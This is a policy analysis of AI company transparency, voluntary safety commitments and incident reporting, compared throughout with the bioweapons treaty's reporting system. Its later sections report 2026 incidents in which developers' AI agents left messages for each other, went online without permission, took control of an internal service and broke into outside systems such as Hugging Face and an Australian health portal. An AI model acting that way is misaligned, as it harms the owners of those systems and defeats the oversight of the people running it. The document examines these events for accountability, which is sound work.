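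By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But the institute notes that these offers apply only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. The offers don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. A promise that a company could have kept alone now depends on verified agreement between rivals, which the BWC's parties have never achieved.

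### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that proposed placing evaluators from outside organisations inside AI companies. He also called for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic unilaterally committed to hosting such evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged that his company would match this commitment, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

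This promise addresses a weakness of the frameworks, since nobody outside a company can see whether it follows its own document. An evaluator based inside the company could notice a skipped test or a threshold that the company had crossed without saying so. The benefit to the public will depend on whom the evaluators are allowed to tell. A company that hosts evaluators can also obstruct them, as Syria did with the chemical weapons inspectors, and no company had promised in its framework not to interfere with outside testers' findings. The pledge is less than four weeks old, so it is too early to say whether these evaluators will have more freedom.

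The second new promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

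These requests are sensible because they match gaps that Stelling and colleagues found. OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA had scored zero for internal audit. Google DeepMind, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI had scored 10 per cent or less for having a board committee that oversees risk. If the six companies carry out the accord, most of them will have better oversight than their frameworks promise.

The accord's coverage is less impressive, since all six signatories had already published a framework. The eight Seoul signatories that failed to publish one did not sign, and the accord includes no Chinese or European company. An auditor also normally reports to the company that pays for the work, so a company can hire one without reporting to anyone outside, and the public may learn only that an audit took place.

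Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). An official with that job could ask to see the auditors' findings, but a company could refuse under a voluntary accord.

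## Developer disclosure about AI models

AI companies publish much more about what their models can do than about their risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined sixteen companies that had promised to report on both. By the end of 2024, all sixteen had published something about their models' capabilities, but only five had published safety evaluations. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a later study that shares two authors with the first, found a similar gap. Twelve of thirteen companies had published tests of what their main model could do, but only four had published tests of its risks by its release.

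The reason is probably commercial. A high test score attracts customers, while a published risk could help someone who later sues the company. Governments never had this incentive under the BWC, because CBM reports don't bring them customers. Companies may well therefore report more than states on subjects that help sales, but no more than states on other subjects.

Several companies have weakened their safety frameworks after publishing them. A system card is harder to weaken later because it describes a model that already exists, but a company can still publish it late, leave out unflattering information, or not write one.

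### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Foundation models are large AI models that companies adapt for many tasks. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities have three times graded the companies that build these models on transparency. The first round covered ten companies, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023).

Each edition has 100 indicators, and a company gets a point for each one it discloses enough about. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. Companies get points for disclosure regardless of what it reveals, so a company that reported paying the people who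 produce its training data poorly would get the same point as one that reported paying them well.

Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on their flagship model, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, the researchers compiled reports from public documents because they considered these companies too important to leave out. An AI agent helped them search. For each company, it found information on an average of 13 indicators that the researchers had missed, but missed information on eight that they had found. The researchers still had to check its findings, some of which only looked relevant. Even so, the result is encouraging for reporting systems that have more documents than their staff can read.

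Two researchers then independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The companies had a chance to respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. A score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put into responding.

The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. The other ten companies averaged about 30. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, and xAI came last with 14 each.

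IBM scored higher than xAI even though it never published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, while xAI did publish one. The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these customers want to know about the data and risks they are taking on. IBM also has less to lose from disclosure. It estimated the total cost of one of its models at $10 million, so a rival that learned how IBM built it would not learn how to build a frontier model.

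Companies disclosed least about their training data. On average they met 15 per cent of the indicators on its basic properties, and eight of the thirteen disclosed nothing about its size, languages or subject matter. The next lowest averages were for how much people use the model (25 per cent), the computing power behind it (26 per cent) and its effects after release (29 per cent). Ten companies disclosed no key information about the environmental impact of building their model.

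No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it uses to evaluate its model. This matters because a model that has seen the questions in training can score high without being able to solve similar problems.

Other published results are also hard to check. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. Eight companies listed the safeguards they had trained into their models, but only three published evidence of how well those safeguards work.

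Of the companies that the Index team contacted, 74 per cent submitted a report in 2024 (14 of 19) and 30 per cent did in 2025 (seven of 23). Anthropic stopped preparing its own report but discussed its score with the researchers at length, so the drop slightly overstates the loss of interest. Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple and several others declined to take part, while Zhipu and Stability AI didn't reply. One company said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

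### Comparing the three editions

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Six companies were scored in all three years.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
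| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Much of the rise in 2024 followed a change of method. In 2023 the researchers looked only for information that was already public. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies used these to publish new information on an average of 17 indicators each, so transparency did improve.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the indicators changed. Only nine stayed the same, 36 were based on old ones, and 55 were new. Some became stricter. A company could previously get a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company could therefore lose points even if it still disclosed everything it had before.

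The list of companies also changed, and newcomers such as xAI and Alibaba pulled the average down with low scores. The average for the six long-standing companies fell by 11 points, compared with 17 for the full list, so the change of companies may explain roughly a third of the fall. The table can't show how much of the rest comes from harder questions.

Some companies began to disclose less. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and the amount of computation in 2024, but neither in 2025. Meta had stated how many chips it used to train an earlier model, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft as its computing provider, though this was already widely known.

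The ranking is probably more reliable than the scores, because all the companies face the same questions in any one year. Among the six, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-last. Both companies probably disclose less than they did, at least relative to their competitors. But the Index doesn't show that the whole industry has become 17 points less transparent.

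### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House did not set up a system to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

Wang and colleagues tried to check whether the companies had kept their commitments by breaking these into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. They used only documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on only 76 per cent of the scores, partly because the promises were vague. For example, the companies had promised to protect children without specifying what would count as doing so.

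The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off date. Average scores varied widely across the eight commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
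| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Testing models by trying to make them misbehave | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score is misleading because half of the sixteen companies made no models that produce sound or images, yet got full marks for a commitment that didn't apply to them. If this commitment were excluded, the overall average would be about 47 per cent.

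Public evidence was weakest on how companies protect their model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's controls. The study gives two averages because it treats Palantir inconsistently. The text lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points, while the table of results gives it full marks. Either way, at least ten companies had published too little about protecting their weights to earn any points.

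The next weakest score, on rewards for reporting flaws, is more puzzling, because a company that offers rewards needs people to know about them. Eight companies showed no evidence of either new rewards or an existing programme that covered their AI systems. Salesforce claimed credit for its reward programme without specifying that it included AI.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish anything, so a company could have protected its weights perfectly and still scored zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that companies that make a public promise to a government should also show the public how they kept it. That is a reasonable standard for future promises, but stricter than what the companies agreed to in 2023.

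The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the rest. But these companies might have tested their models and published the results even if the White House hadn't asked. Comparing their behaviour before and after July 2023 would be more informative.

Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done about each part of it. Anthropic already keeps a web page that lists its promises alongside its actions on them. The company still decides whether an action is enough, but the page gives critics something specific to dispute.

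### Trade secrets and security

Some disclosure would do harm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company that described all of its server security would help anyone who wanted to steal its model weights. Google told the Index researchers that details of its training data could help someone poison that data by planting harmful material where the company will collect it.

Google argued that the total amount of computation reveals little by itself, but that together with the model's size, its design and a summary of its data, it could help a competitor or an attacker work out how Google builds its models. Google considers this risk greater than the benefit of publishing the figure. Anthropic's documents were less specific. For 27 of the 100 indicators, the company gave the same explanation, that it withholds proprietary information to protect "competitive advantages and intellectual property".

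Companies can disclose much about their security without giving away the dangerous details. Each indicator on weight security in Wang and colleagues' study was satisfied by at least one company. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff, and that fact is of little use to a thief. In the 2025 Index, eight of thirteen companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their weights. Wan and colleagues report that some companies did so for the first time in response to questions for the Index. Companies may therefore disclose more when asked precise questions than when they have only made vague promises.

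IBM is a less convincing example for the critics. It satisfied all 34 indicators on what went into its model, but a company with a cheap model and business customers gives up less by disclosing this than Google would. DeepSeek, which disclosed the type and number of chips it used and the length of its final training run, is a better example because it competes more directly with the leading developers.

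Google's argument about combining facts is plausible, but outsiders can't easily test it, because any fact that seems harmless alone could be revealing when combined with others. The argument also doesn't cover everything that companies withhold. Disclosing how much a model's training data overlaps with its tests, or how often its safeguards fail, would mainly embarrass the company and would teach competitors very little about how to build a model.

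Companies may also have legal reasons for secrecy that they don't mention. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Keeping data sources secret protects a company from authors and publishers as well as from rivals, and the public can't tell which reason mattered more.

AI companies could copy the governments that send one public and one restricted version of their CBM report. They would give sensitive figures to a government or an independent evaluator and publish the rest. This would meet most of Google's objections, but it would not help researchers check the company's claims independently.

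### Late and missing system cards

Some companies have released a model without a system card. Secrecy doesn't explain this, since they could have published a card without the sensitive parts. In two cases from spring 2025, the developers justified the omission by how they had classified the model.

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, calling it its most capable model yet. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics considered this a breach of promises Google had made to the White House and at an international summit. Google published a card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch, while it was still calling the model a "preview" and limiting what users could do with it.

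Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, told Fortune that the late card lacked key results, such as whether testers could trick the model into giving instructions for a biological weapon. He suggested that Google either hadn't finished its safety tests or had decided to publish the results only once the model was available to all its users. The second explanation would be less alarming, but people outside the company were already using the model.

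OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, also without a system card. A spokesperson said that it "is not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate system card", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI had said that the model outperformed some of its existing models on certain tests, especially in programming.

Whether this broke OpenAI's promise to the White House depends on the version of the text. The July 2023 version, which OpenAI signed, covers models more powerful than any available at the time, and it lists GPT-4 among the available models. GPT-4.1 was presumably more powerful than GPT-4, so the promise arguably covered it. In September 2023 the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own most advanced model, which GPT-4.1 probably wasn't.

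The exemption lets the developer decide which models are minor. The word "principal" in the BWC's biodefence form similarly left the United States free to omit its germ factory. Exempting a minor model might be sensible, because writing a full card takes time and the risks may already be familiar. A stricter rule would require a card on the day anyone outside the company can use the model, whatever the company calls it, and allow a short card for a small change.

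Meta's Llama 4 is a milder case. Meta published a model card, which included an estimate of greenhouse gas emissions from training, but Wan and colleagues found no technical report like the one released with Llama 2. Anyone who checked only for a model card would have missed this change.

The content of the cards also varies a lot. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what seven developers reported about testing whether their models could help with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 Opus described more than ten evaluations over sixteen pages, with comparisons to people and other models. The institute rated Google's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed and found nothing from DeepSeek about such tests of its R1 model.

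These three cases show that even rich companies with experience writing these documents have missed the most natural deadline, the model's release. Three cases are too few to show how often developers release a model without proper documentation. Three weeks is a short delay by the standards of the BWC, but a popular model can reach many users in that time.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The closest AI equivalent of the CBM forms is a questionnaire about the G7's code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The G7 agreed the code, which lists eleven actions, in 2023 as part of the Hiroshima AI Process, begun that year under Japan's presidency. The OECD launched the questionnaire in February 2025. Organisations use it to describe how they assess and manage risks, report incidents and share information.

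The OECD set the first deadline for 15 April 2025, coincidentally the date CBM reports are also due. It published the first answers that month, from 19 organisations, according to *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page now gives a first-round total of 25. That is a better start than the first CBM exchange, which drew 17 states.

Nobody can calculate the questionnaire's coverage as they can for the BWC, because any eligible organisation may answer. By the launch, thirteen companies had pledged to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies, such as Fujitsu and NTT. Meta, xAI and Mistral were the most notable absentees from that list.

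No Chinese company was on it either, though this may not have been the companies' choice. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* restricts participation to organisations based in certain jurisdictions. The questionnaire began with the G7, so it was likely to attract companies from friendly countries first.

The OECD launched a second version on 28 May 2026, with a simpler format meant to attract small and medium-sized businesses and companies that use AI without developing it. By then, more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it, according to the OECD (2026), which would be at least twice the first round's total. But the number of reports could rise quickly while coverage of frontier developers stayed the same. The public would learn less about the most dangerous systems from fifty reports by small firms that use someone else's model than from one good report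 by xAI.

The more important test is whether organisations report again. The pilot rules require them to complete the questionnaire at least every twelve months, with no penalty if they don't. Organisations can now submit at any time, which makes reporting easier to schedule but late reports harder to notice. The OECD's next review will draw on reports received by 1 September 2026 and should show how many of the original 25 organisations have reported again.

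The questionnaire is clearly better than the CBM forms in one way, because the OECD publishes every answer in full and analyses them. Perset and Fialho Esposito examined 20 of the first submissions for the OECD. They found that many organisations were using increasingly sophisticated methods to evaluate and reduce risks, including tests in which people try to make a model misbehave, according to an OECD press release in EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*.

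This finding is based on what organisations wrote about themselves. Each must attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, but nobody visits to check. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the OECD does not intend a listing as an endorsement or certification. A customer who saw a company's name on the OECD's website could easily assume otherwise.

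As with CBMs, some of the benefit goes to those who write the reports. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says participants told the organisers that the exercise had helped them internally. That is plausible, but organisations that had volunteered could be expected to say so.

The main weakness is in the questions. *Unmitigated?* (2026) points out that even the second version doesn't ask which AI risks an organisation faces or which safeguard addresses which risk. A company that sells a medical chatbot could truthfully describe its risk committee, staff training and yearly review, and its report would count as complete even if it never mentioned that the chatbot sometimes recommends the wrong dose.

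The same study found that 71 of the world's 100 largest companies publicly reported at least one AI safeguard, but rarely linked it to a particular risk. Model developers do somewhat better. Of the eight companies in the 2025 Index that listed the safeguards in their models, five explained which risks the safeguards were meant to reduce.

*Unmitigated?* proposes that organisations report against a standard list of controls and state which risk each control addresses. Such lists already exist. NIST, the American standards agency, lists 72 subcategories of good practice in its risk management framework. Answers in this form would be much easier to compare between companies and from year to year. But they would take longer to write, and the OECD has just simplified its questionnaire to persuade more organisations to answer it.

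## Sharing AI incidents between companies and between governments

The OECD's questionnaire is annual, which is too slow for reporting incidents. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself) breaks into a company's systems, the company needs to know quickly so that it can shut the agent out and check what it took. In 2026, several developers admitted, mostly months after the events, that their agents had accessed outside systems without authorisation. OpenAI took about nine days to tell Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and data. It took 84 days to tell the Australian government about a breach of a health data portal.

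Voluntary channels for this kind of information already existed, but the first warning does not seem to have come through them in any of these cases.

### The developers' private channel

In March 2025, all the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about the risks of frontier AI (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about flaws in models, such as "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), and about threats, meaning attempts by outsiders to steal or tamper with a model. They also share information about "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help with a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

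The Forum spent about a year working out the terms with the companies' experts and lawyers. Competitors who exchange information can violate antitrust law, and each company wanted to protect its intellectual property. A member may use what it receives only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, such as improving its tests or its defences. These limits probably make companies more willing to share, because a rival isn't allowed to use a warning to build a better product.

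Only the members can see what they share. The full text of the agreement isn't public either, as a commenter pointed out in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether or how anyone would enforce it.

The Forum hasn't published how many items its members have shared or which companies sent them. In February 2026 it reported that members had "successfully shared" information, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them make their models safer (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*). In May it called the first year's results "promising". These statements would be true whether six companies exchanged files every week or two had done so a few times. By contrast, the BWC's Implementation Support Unit publishes which states have reported,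 even though most of the reports are not public.

All six Forum members signed the agreement, but they are less than a third of the companies that promised safety frameworks in Seoul. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers are not part of it. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and to explore sharing with governments. Sharing with governments was already part of its mandate when it began in July 2023.

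The agreement also fits the incidents of 2026 poorly. It uses "threats" to mean attacks by people on models, but in these incidents models attacked other people's computers. A developer could perhaps report such an event as a capability of concern, but only the other members, such as Google and Meta, would receive the report. Hugging Face, whose systems the agents had entered, isn't a member, so it wouldn't have been warned even if the channel had worked perfectly.

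The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that information sharing can't serve every purpose. It distinguishes sharing, which is continuous and mutual, from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to an authority after a serious event. Some laws now set deadlines for these reports. Near misses and minor anomalies belong in voluntary sharing, because an authority that received all of them would struggle to find the serious ones. Notifying victims falls under a third category, incident response, which the developer's own technical, legal and security teams usually lead, so victims depend on the people with the most to lose from telling them.

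### Public databases and a common format

Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database, a public database whose editors check submissions before publishing them. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to find incidents in news stories. Both publish running totals, which count only the incidents people have noticed and written about, so a rise could mean that AI systems are failing more often or that journalists have become more interested in them.

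Neither database can list an event that only the developer knows about. When an OpenAI agent entered the Australian portal in June, the software had no news story to find, and nobody outside the company was likely to submit a report.

The OECD has also designed a standard format for incident reports. Its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria that describe the AI system, the event and the effects on people. The OECD chose them from 88 candidates drawn from the two databases, its AI classification system and its product recalls portal. With a shared format, an official in Canberra could see that a reported failure resembled one in London, even if the two governments had different laws.

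The format is non-binding and each country can adapt it, so each government decides who reports, to whom, and who may read the reports. There seems to be no public count of the countries or companies that use it. The BWC's record suggests that a common format alone won't persuade many governments to report.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that researchers broadly support incident reporting, but that proposals for it have conflicting goals and designs. For example, a system meant to help engineers learn needs many reports of small mistakes and may have to promise anonymity, while one meant to hold companies to account has to name them.

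### How long the 2026 incidents took to come out

In the table below, "by" marks the latest possible date where the exact one is uncertain.

| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to the victim | Public disclosure | First to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 10 September | 10 September | By November | Unclear |
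| Anthropic models in outside systems | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google agents in outside systems | May | By September | Unclear | September | The press |

Hugging Face found and stopped the attack itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

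OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. According to its technical report on the incident, it contacted Hugging Face the next day about exposed login details, concluded that its agents were probably behind the breach, and told Hugging Face so. OpenAI made a public statement on 21 July. Hugging Face's announcement was already public, which probably made the connection easier to see.

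Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* puts the delay at roughly ten days, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. According to OpenAI's dates, OpenAI told Hugging Face nine days after the breach began and seven days after it ended. Most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the activity, since it told Hugging Face a day after noticing.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to respond. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and going online without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were misusing an internal service, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, found that agents had gained control of it, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were online again a day later. OpenAI concedes that,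 in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of these signals.

The Forum wants companies to voluntarily share near misses like the events of May and June, because another developer running similar tests could have checked for the same behaviour. OpenAI said nothing publicly about those events until after the breach. It may have told the other members privately, but nobody outside the Forum would know.

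OpenAI issued its first public statement promptly, but left out what data the agents had accessed and how long they had been inside. Its account of how they got in also differed from Hugging Face's. Other AI executives demanded more details, and OpenAI promised a report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 28 July, OpenAI added seven bullet points, disclosing that the unreleased model involved was a research prototype it had never meant to release and that agents had also used accounts on four other services (OpenAI, 2026). *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared OpenAI's disclosure unfavourably with Hugging Face's.

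OpenAI published its full 37-page report on 26 August, 36 days after its first statement. The independent research groups METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages of analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The decision not to stop the test after the June alert fell outside that window. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing that decision, but the outside reviewers had no mandate to assess it.

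Disclosure took much longer in the Australian case. On 18 June, during training and evaluation inside OpenAI, a model entered parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service that weren't open to the public. OpenAI told the government 84 days later, on 10 September. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) says the company reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. That is reassuring, but the government had no reason to check for itself until OpenAI told it about the incident.

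This delay could mean that OpenAI's monitoring missed the Medicare event until September, or that OpenAI found it in July and held the information for weeks. On 28 July, when the event was already 40 days old, OpenAI was reviewing its agents' past activity after the Hugging Face breach and said it would keep notifying the owners of affected services. Companies should have to report both when an event happened and when they discovered it, because the date of discovery matters as much as the date of the event.

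Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first statement. The earliest dated from April, so it was at least three months old. The timing suggests that OpenAI's embarrassment prompted Anthropic to look through its records, or to publish what it had already found. Google confirmed its May events in September, after a press report, so its delay was also at least three months and might have been longer without the report.

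These delays are shorter than those the BWC's yearly forms allow, but they are long for a computer system, whose owner can change a password within minutes of learning it was stolen. The four cases may also give too favourable a picture, because the table can't include incidents that developers have kept quiet or haven't noticed.

For comparison, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published within about eight days of its test runs in July. Its job was easier because it had planned the tests, so it didn't have to reconstruct weeks of unexpected activity, and it had no product to protect. Still, its speed makes it hard to argue that a careful report needs three months.

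### Why developers keep quiet, and why they share

Developers have an obvious reason to stay silent, which is liability. Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to law enforcement when OpenAI identified the agents as its own, so OpenAI was admitting responsibility for something its victim considered a crime. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Other victims may be less forgiving, and lawyers commonly advise companies to wait until they know all the facts.

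Concern for reputation also discourages disclosure. A company that searches its records and admits what it finds looks worse than one that never searched, and it may lose customers to a rival with the same problem.

Security is a better reason to delay publishing an incident than to delay telling the victim. If a developer describes a flaw before the software's maker has fixed it, criminals can exploit it. OpenAI left the affected software out of its first statement and named it a week later. But this risk doesn't justify withholding the information from the victim, who has to fix its own systems.

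Competition is more of a problem for detailed reports. An honest account of how an unreleased model escaped a test also shows rivals what the model can do. The Forum warns that sharing soon loses its value if companies fear that it will put them at a competitive disadvantage or expose them to lawsuits or penalties.

The strongest case for sharing incidents is that it can help the victim. While investigating, Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The models' safety filters blocked the work because the material looked like an attack, so the company used an open-weight model (which anyone can download and run) on its own machines. Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it gave Hugging Face access to its models without those restrictions. Earlier contact between the companies could have saved the investigators a lot of trouble.

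Developers also benefit from sharing incidents. A company that discloses an incident first can explain it before a journalist does, and Google was worse off for not doing so. The company may also get warnings from others in return, although one that expects to receive them anyway has little reason to share its own.

Other industries have made this choice easier. American pilots can send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA removes the names and analyses the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional mistake if the pilot reports it within ten days. In cyber-security, the custom is to tell the software's maker about a flaw privately and allow time to fix it before publishing. OpenAI followed this custom on 6 July, when it told the maker of its internal service about a flaw one day after finding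 the damage. There seems to be no equally settled custom for telling people that your agent has been inside their computers. AI also has no equivalent of NASA, because the Forum belongs to the companies that would be reporting.

The Forum doesn't want sharing information to trigger a duty to report it to a regulator, since companies would then share less. It also warns that tight deadlines produce unreliable reports. Its members have an interest in longer deadlines because they would have to meet them, but the concern is justified. OpenAI's first statement, for example, was incomplete and left a false impression of the model's future. Companies could address this by sending the victim a short warning within a day and publishing a full report within weeks, which is roughly what OpenAI did once it had noticed the breach.

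### The channel between Washington and Beijing

AI incidents that cross borders can cause trouble between governments, especially if one mistakes an accident for an attack. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, April 2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when a government should raise an AI incident with other countries. It proposed a common set that each country could apply within its own laws.

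Five months later, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for such incidents during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. On 25 September, the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that China's State Council used the same words the next day but kept the term AI. Both governments also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in or before November.

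According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "SI". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) didn't use the term. The difference may be only a matter of taste, but if officials ever took the American term literally, they could argue that they didn't have to report an ordinary AI agent that had hacked a hospital, because it wasn't intelligent enough to count.

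The dialogue grew out of trade talks led by Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry said the two men would set up the dialogue and had already held a first session. Their involvement gives it senior backing, but ties it to a relationship in which the two countries regularly threaten each other with tariffs and export controls.

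In November, Bessent gave a fuller description than either government had in September. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He gave no start date and didn't explain how alerts would be handled (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)). Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a serious incident or what the recipient of an alert should do. China didn't mention the exchange of testing methods in its public summary.

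Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but he did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Bessent said in a television interview that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks mentioned that agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

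There is no public sign that the incident channel is working yet, or that either government has used it. It may be that nothing serious enough has happened, that nobody has decided what is serious enough, or that both governments prefer to keep their alerts secret. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, and they have the same difficulty with the Frontier Model Forum.

Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in the other country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If a case like the Australian portal happened in China, it would meet Triolo's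 threshold but probably not Chan's.

Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. American officials can't warn the Chinese government about an agent that its developer hasn't reported to them or hasn't noticed. OpenAI took 84 days to inform Australia, a close American ally.

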